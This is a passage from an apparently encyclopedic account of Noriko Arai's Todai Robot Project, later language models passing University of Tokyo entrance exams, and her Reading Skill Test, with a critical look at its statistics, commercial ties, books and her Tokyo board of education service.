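In 2016 Benesse also estimated that Torobo-kun had at least an 80% chance of getting into 535 of 756 universities, or 71%, up from 474 of 750 the year before. The count is generous because a university counted if Torobo-kun met that threshold for even one course or admission route. It did so at 512 of 584 private universities, many of which let applicants rely on a few strong subjects, and at 23 of 172 national and other public universities, which usually require more subjects.

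### Giving up on Todai

The team presented these results in Tokyo on 14 November 2016 and announced that it would suspend its attempts at mock Center Tests, Glocal Khabar reported. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but Arai had stopped aiming for Todai.

The scores help explain why. The overall result had stalled at about 57, and the subjects that depended most on reading, Japanese and English, were still close to average. Arai did not expect more data or faster computers to fix this. In her 2014 slides, she had argued that statistics contributes nothing to exact understanding of language, and that nobody yet knew whether logic could do better. In later slides, published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, she wrote more bluntly that AI cannot understand meaning or guarantee that it is right. She added that a system with a lot of data and deep learning often gets the right answer,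 and concluded that such systems could get into good private universities but could not pass the hardest exams.

She also worried about what happens when people get used to answers that are only roughly right. In her 2016 essay in Hitachi Hyoron, she compared AI to a microwave. People know rice cakes taste better grilled, but microwaving them is less work, and in time people stop noticing the difference. When journalists asked her whether AI would ever have emotions, she replied that people would lose theirs first, but none of the journalists printed her answer.

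The first strong evidence against her forecast came from her former partners. NTT and its university colleagues kept working on English and scored 185 out of 200 on the written paper of the real 2019 Center Test, a deviation score of 64.1. Torobo-kun had scored 95 on the 2016 mock. NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that they started with XLNet, a model trained on a huge amount of text, which scored 154 after they adapted it to the exam. They then worked on the question types it was bad at. One type involves finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a passage. There were too few past examples to learn from, so the team made its own by changing the order of sentences in ordinary texts. On recent papers, the model's correct answers to these questions rose from 6 out of 15 to all 15.

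### Language models sit the exam

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has since tested ChatGPT on real Todai papers. ChatGPT failed in 2024 and passed for the first time in 2025, according to the news summary *AI Does Better Than Students in Japanese Tests*. In January 2026 it scored 97% on the Common Test across 15 subjects (bne IntelliNews, *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*, 2026). *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (Asia News Network, 2026) describes the full trial that spring, which combined the Common Test with Todai's own papers. ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences and 452 in the humanities, while the top successful applicants scored 453 and 434, according to Tokyo Weekender. Its mathematics score was perfect (Kyodo News, *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*).

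Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, got a similar result in a separate trial. Within days of the exam, it gave Todai's 2026 papers to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three scored above 80% in both the sciences and the humanities and got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper. The usual pass mark for the two stages combined is about 60%. In July, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder mathematics test than Todai's. Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reported that no AI had done this before.

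World history was Torobo-kun's best subject on the Center Test but may have been ChatGPT's worst on the Todai papers. ChatGPT scored only 25% in it, according to the summary of LifePrompt's trials. The summary is a weak source, but the written history paper had been hard for Torobo-kun too.

Arai's forecast was wrong. AI passed the Todai entrance exam about four years after her original deadline, using statistical learning from enormous amounts of text, the kind of method she had least faith in. Her own approach of using small datasets and hand-written grammars did not succeed either, although it was a reasonable choice for a Japanese university team in 2011.

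Her claim about understanding is harder to test. If understanding means being able to guarantee a correct answer, language models lack it because they sometimes make confident mistakes, but students who get into Todai also make mistakes and would lack it too. If it means something else, such as a connection between words and the things they refer to, an exam score is only indirect evidence. A high score rules out the simplest version of her argument, in which a system that lacks understanding must do badly on questions that require careful reading. It is unclear whether Arai has changed her mind on either point since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

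The scores matter more for the project's original purpose, though. NII wanted to find out where AI could replace people, and an employer deciding whether to use a program will mostly care how well it does the work.

### Recognition

The project made Arai known abroad well before language models overtook it. In her 2017 TED talk about it, "Can a robot pass a university entrance exam?", she also discussed what schools should teach. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron invited her and other leading AI researchers to join him when he announced France's new AI strategy. By then she was spending much of her time on a reading test that had grown out of the project.

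Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing gave Arai and her co-authors an outstanding paper award in 2016. In 2024, it gave one of its 30th anniversary awards to a paper of theirs.

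## The Reading Skill Test and the institute that runs it

### A survey of first-year students

Arai was already worried about how well students read when she launched the Todai Robot Project. Around 2010 she chaired the education committee of the Mathematical Society of Japan, with Uno as her deputy. Many lecturers had begun to wonder whether students understood what they heard in class. A student who misreads definitions and theorems can't learn the mathematics. In 2011 the committee surveyed about 6,000 first-year university students, although the March earthquake had just happened.

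Uno recalls that Arai wanted arguments about education to rest on evidence. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics helped with the analysis, and newspapers and the public broadcaster NHK covered the results. Arai seems to have blamed education policy for the results. KAKEN lists an article she wrote about the survey in 2012 with the statistician Koken Ozaki, whose title refers to the effects of "utopian" education reform. A wrong answer in a mathematics survey can come from weak mathematics as well as weak reading, so the survey could only suggest a reading problem, and Arai's next test was about reading itself.

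### Six kinds of question

NII announced the Reading Skill Test in July 2016. *リーディングスキルテストで測る読解力とは* (2016), which Arai wrote to explain the test for the announcement, divides reading into eleven processes, from splitting a sentence into phrases to catching one's own mistakes. Even the grammatical processes can depend on knowledge of the world. In Japanese, "I went to Hiroshima with Okada" and "I went to Okayama and Hiroshima" differ by one character. To see that the sentences have different structures, a reader has to know that Okada is a surname and Okayama is a place.

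The questions use factual texts of up to about 200 characters, mainly from school textbooks and newspapers. There are six types:

- Sentence structure: find the subject, verb or object of a sentence.
- Reference: find what a pronoun or an omitted subject refers to.
- Paraphrase: decide whether two sentences mean the same.
- Inference: decide whether a statement is true, false or impossible to judge from the text.
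- Matching text to pictures: choose every diagram or graph that fits the text.
- Applying definitions: choose every example that fits a definition, either from a dictionary or from mathematics and science.

One paraphrase question, from a middle school textbook, asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the first, the shogunate, Japan's military government, expels the Portuguese in 1639 and orders the feudal lords to guard the coast. In the second, the Portuguese also have to leave in 1639, but the lords order the shogunate to guard the coast. The right answer is "different", but a reader who only picks out keywords will think the sentences mean the same because they share most of their words.

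At first the software chose questions at random, because Arai's team didn't know how hard each one was. Once enough people had answered a question, the team could estimate its difficulty. The later, adaptive version estimates a person's ability from their first few answers and then picks questions near that level. According to the institute's *リーディングスキルテスト（RST）のご案内* (2020), a brochure for companies, people get an ability score for each type of question, and 0 is the average for middle school pupils.

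### What pupils got wrong

About 24,000 people, most of them middle and high school pupils, took the test between April 2016 and July 2017. The institute's brochure for schools, *リーディングスキルテストで測る力*, reprints the Asahi newspaper's report on the results. On the question about the shogunate, 42% of middle school pupils and 27% of high school pupils answered "same". In another question, pupils read that 28% of Major League baseball players came from outside the United States and had to choose the matching graph. Only 12% of middle school pupils and 28% of high school pupils chose the one showing 72% American players.

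Pupils also filled in a questionnaire, and Arai's team found no link between their test scores and whether they liked reading, how long they studied or how much they used a smartphone. Schools where more pupils received public help with school costs had lower scores, but this comparison between schools doesn't show how much poverty affects an individual child's reading.

The best known results use a different measure, the share of pupils whose scores are not clearly better than guessing. Arai's team uses it because every question is multiple choice, so pupils can get some answers right without understanding anything. The last column of the table gives this share for ninth-graders, who are in the final year of middle school, in March 2018. The third column is an illustration that does not come from the institute, and gives the number of right answers out of ten that a pupil would need to beat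 guessing at the usual 5% significance level. For questions that ask pupils to choose all the options that apply, the calculation assumes that they have to tick exactly the right ones.

| Question type | Answer format | Needed out of ten (illustration) | Not shown to beat guessing, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | One of four | 6 | 15.6% |
| Reference | One of four | 6 | 18.9% |
| Paraphrase | Same or different | 9 | 43.7% |
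| Inference | One of three | 7 | 65.1% |
| Matching text to pictures | All that apply, out of four | 3 | 23.8% |
| Definitions from dictionaries | All that apply, out of four | 3 | 41.1% |
| Definitions from maths and science | All that apply, out of four | 3 | 70.7% |

The shares were higher among seventh-graders, at 80.3% for inference and 86.0% for definitions from maths and science. The share for definitions fell to 53.8% in tenth grade but rose to 69.5% in eleventh. Pupils are unlikely to forget how to read definitions in a year. Each grade had different pupils, possibly from very different schools, so the table is weak evidence about how reading develops with age.

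### What "no better than guessing" means

Failing to beat guessing on a few questions does not show that a pupil can't read. A pupil who gets 45% of four-option questions right in the long run, well above the 25% expected from guessing, will fall short of six right answers out of ten about 74% of the time. A pupil who usually gets 60% right on inference will fall short about 62% of the time, as will one who usually gets 80% right on paraphrase.

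The real test has no fixed number of questions. Each type has a time limit, and pupils answer as many as they can. A trial for a 2019 study used twelve questions of each type, which is hardly better than ten. The pupil who gets 45% right on average would need seven correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% level, and would fall short about 74% of the time. Slow readers are at a particular disadvantage. A pupil who had time for only four paraphrase questions could not meet that standard even with all four right.

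The number of right answers needed to beat guessing also differs between question types, so comparing them is risky. Arai made such a comparison in *リーディングスキルの共同研究*, an article for the school board in Toda, a city north of Tokyo. At one school there, 15% of pupils were at guessing level on matching text to pictures and 85% on inference. She concluded that the pupils picked out keywords, as AI did, and so failed when they had to read closely. She may be right, but part of the gap probably arises because guessing is harder to beat on three-option questions.

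By the same reasoning, the 70.7% for definitions from maths and science is the hardest result to dismiss. If three right answers out of ten are enough, pupils who fell short did very badly. But some may have chosen wrong answers for reasons other than misreading. One sample question defines even numbers as those divisible by 2 and asks which of 65, 8, 0 and 110 are even. Only 32.5% of working adults correctly chose 8, 0 and 110. Many of the others probably left out 0 because they already believed it wasn't even. In her final report on the grant that funded the test, *Development of Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Learners' Basic Language Skills and Cognitive Traits* (2022), Arai wrote that her group had devised a statistical model to detect when people choose a wrong answer because of a mistaken belief.

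Arai was fairly careful about the guessing measure in 2016. She described it as an estimate of how many pupils "may be almost unable" to answer a type of question, and warned that the early figures could change. The institute is much less careful in its brochure for schools, where it concludes from the 2018 data that more than half of middle school pupils are, in some sense, failing to read the questions.

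The developers defend the test mainly by defending its ability scores. Arai reported that trials with 25,000 people had shown the questions to be consistent and reliable. Questions from primary, middle and high school textbooks were about equally hard, which suggests that the test doesn't just measure what people remember from class. The institute also says that an adaptive test can measure ability accurately with far fewer questions than an ordinary one.

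These points are reasonable, but they don't justify the guessing measure. An adaptive test gives better readers harder questions, so the number they get right is a poor guide to how well they read. The results for single questions are better evidence of a problem. When 42% of middle school pupils miss a reversal of who gave an order to whom, many of them have clearly misread the sentence, though one question can't show which pupils read badly in general.

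### Reading or general ability?

In the flyer for its November 2018 forum, the institute advertised an "extremely high" correlation between test scores and the high schools that pupils could get into. Arai went further in her final report and wrote that the ability the test measures largely determines which schools a person can enter.

Tsunenori Ishioka of the National Center for University Entrance Examinations and Shingo Sugawara of NII found a weaker relationship. In their 2019 study, 352 first-year students at eight public universities in Tokyo answered 72 fairly hard reading questions in 38 minutes and sat that year's Center Test papers. The correlation between total scores on the two tests was 0.50, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The reading test's correlation with mathematics was 0.44, but it was only 0.30 with Japanese and 0.25 with written English,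 which is odd for a reading test. Ishioka and Sugawara concluded that the test measures a vague basic ability related to academic achievement in general.

The students had all got into fairly selective universities, and correlations are usually weaker among people of similar ability. Correlations also tend to be higher for school averages than for individuals, because averaging removes much of the noise. The two findings are compatible, but the advertised one is less useful for predicting how an individual pupil will do.

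Ishioka and Sugawara also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions in a test rank people. It was 0.69, compared with about 0.8 for Center Test subjects. They expected the adaptive version to do better. An alpha of 0.69 is good enough for comparing large groups but low for decisions about one person, such as hiring and promotion, for which the institute suggests companies use the test. The study was not fully independent, since Sugawara belonged to Arai's research team.

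Eiki Kabasawa, who teaches at a technical college in Tokyo, had no such connection. He liked Arai's first book on the subject and gave the test to sixteen classes in late 2020. In *リーディングスキルテストでみた令和2年度本校学生の傾向*, he reported that fourth-year students scored no higher than first-years, despite years of reading technical instructions and writing reports. He had tested each class only once, so he couldn't track the same students over time. He noted that the institute does not publish how it calculates the ability scores. He also knew many students with very high scores and poor grades, and suspected that a high score did not guarantee that someone could read a long text. He called this an impression, which is weak evidence, but the test doesn't include long texts.

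International results raise a similar doubt. In 2012 Japan was among the top countries for reading in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Arai replied that PISA uses long texts that require several skills at once, so it can't show where a reader goes wrong. This is a good argument for a diagnostic test, but she also wrote that anyone who reads a long text needs to understand short ones. By that reasoning, if half of Japanese teenagers couldn't read a few sentences, Japan should have done badly in PISA. More likely, many pupils read well enough to get the gist but make mistakes when a small word changes the meaning. Yuri Kagimoto, who tried some of Arai's questions on students at a technical college in Nara, similarly traced errors to skipping over words.

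### The Research Institute of Science for Education

Arai's group developed the test at NII with 31.76 million yen of public research money, granted for 2016 to 2020. To offer it more widely, they set up the Research Institute of Science for Education on 3 July 2017, with Arai as its representative director and head. The institute began charging for the test that August.

Schools, school boards and companies pay for their own pupils or staff to take the test. In 2020 the price was 1,650 yen per person before tax, for groups of at least 20. The institute's members included Nomura Research Institute, Mizuho Securities and Tokyo Shoseki, Japan's largest textbook publisher. The others were NTT, Fujitsu, Nihon Unisys, Benesse and the owner of Yoyogi Seminar, all of which had worked on the Todai Robot Project or supplied its mock exams. In 2019 the institute applied for two patents on methods of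 measuring ability and checking test questions.

About 200,000 people had taken the test by March 2020, and more than 250,000 by May 2022. About 85,000 took it in fiscal 2022, according to the institute's press release of 9 May 2023. Uno's figure of 100,000 pupils a year, from his 2022 tribute, is probably rounded up. At the 2020 price, 85,000 tests would bring in about 140 million yen a year, although the institute may have changed its prices or given discounts.

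Toda was one of the first cities to use the test widely. Its school board tested everyone from sixth to ninth grade and worked with NII towards the goal of every pupil being able to read textbooks correctly by the end of middle school. In an article for Benesse, Arai praised Toda's teachers for taking the test themselves and then writing their own questions. She advised them to set problems with missing or unnecessary information, and to ask pupils to identify the subject of a sentence when the text left it out. Her team also helped Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, design a reading curriculum.

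In Fukushima prefecture, 789 primary and 896 middle school pupils at fourteen schools took the test. The primary pupils were weakest on reference and the middle school pupils on paraphrase. A newsletter for Fukushima's teachers said that teachers had always told pupils to read the textbook carefully without realising that many couldn't. Such results can help a teacher decide what pupils should practise. There is much less evidence that practice raises the scores, or that higher scores lead to better grades.

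Schools also had to enter an ID for every pupil. In May 2023 the institute announced talks with Tokyo Shoseki and NTT Communications about linking the test to their online services for schools, My Assess and Manabi Pocket. The links would save schools from entering the IDs and make it easier to compare reading scores with other test results. The partners were aiming for 2024, but it is unclear whether they met that date.

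Arai devised the test, heads the institute that sells it and writes the books that promote it. The institute's 2020 brochure advertises two of these books and includes an interview with the president of Toyota Systems, a company that tested its entire staff and had appointed Arai as a technical adviser. Most of the claims about the test's accuracy and its links with success come from people with a stake in it. For example, the claim that scores are linked to productivity at work rests on interviews with companies. These ties don't make Arai's findings wrong, and many researchers run organisations that put their work into practice.

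### The books

Arai's best-known book, *AI vs. 教科書が読めない子どもたち* ("AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks"), came out in February 2018. She and Ozaki had already made its central argument in *デジタライゼーション時代に求められる人材育成* (2017), a short paper on education and work. They argued that AI would take over routine jobs and leave people those that require understanding meaning and context. But the reading test had shown that many people read as superficially as AI does, so they would struggle in the remaining jobs. Arai and Ozaki suggested that Japanese lessons should focus more on logical reading. Arai also predicted that AI would do half of all white-collar work in 2030, according to Nippon.com's *A Warning About Japan's Future?*.

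The part of this argument about AI is out of date, since language models now pass the Todai exam. But someone who can't follow a textbook will still find it hard to learn a new job, whatever AI can do. If anything, that difficulty matters more when jobs change quickly.

The book won seven prizes. The Japan Essayist Club gave it its award in June 2018, and the business book magazine TOPPOINT named it the best of the first half of the year. That autumn it won the Ishibashi Tanzan Prize, the Yamamoto Shichihei Prize, the Okawa Publishing Prize and an award from a human resources organisation. In July 2019 it won a prize at Japan's Business Book Awards. Arai also received the education prize in the 2018 Avon Awards to Women.

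In the sequel, *AIに負けない子どもを育てる* ("Raising Children Who Won't Lose to AI", 2019), she described lessons schools had tried and gave advice to parents and to adults who wanted to read better. It included a sample test, which Kabasawa tried on 42 students before paying for the full version. She published two more books on reading in 2025, including *シン読解力* ("New Reading Comprehension").

Arai received a second grant, for 2021 to 2025, to develop a standard test of the literacy that people need in the 21st century. *Assessing the Ability to Read and Interpret Mathematical Definitions* (2025), which she wrote with Teiko Arai, Naoya Todo and Ozaki, is about the type of question that pupils had found hardest.

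### Tokyo's board of education

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government published Arai's curriculum vitae on 3 June 2021, very likely with her nomination to the Tokyo Metropolitan Board of Education. The governor appoints the board's members with the consent of the metropolitan assembly. Arai joined on 15 June, according to the minutes of the board's 24 June meeting.

Members serve four-year terms, but she left after about two and a half years at most. The board's membership list for April 2025 has other people in all five members' seats, and the last of them joined on 21 December 2023.

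At her first meeting, the board discussed how it reviews high school textbooks. Officials had counted features such as map-reading exercises and mentions of natural disasters. Arai said she read textbooks every day to find material for the Reading Skill Test, and high school social studies textbooks were especially hard to read because publishers packed in too many facts. Counting features could make this worse, since a higher number looks better. She suggested that the board also use software to analyse vocabulary, sentence length and sentence structure. The official in charge agreed that the books still contained a lot of facts and promised to consider how to improve the reviews.
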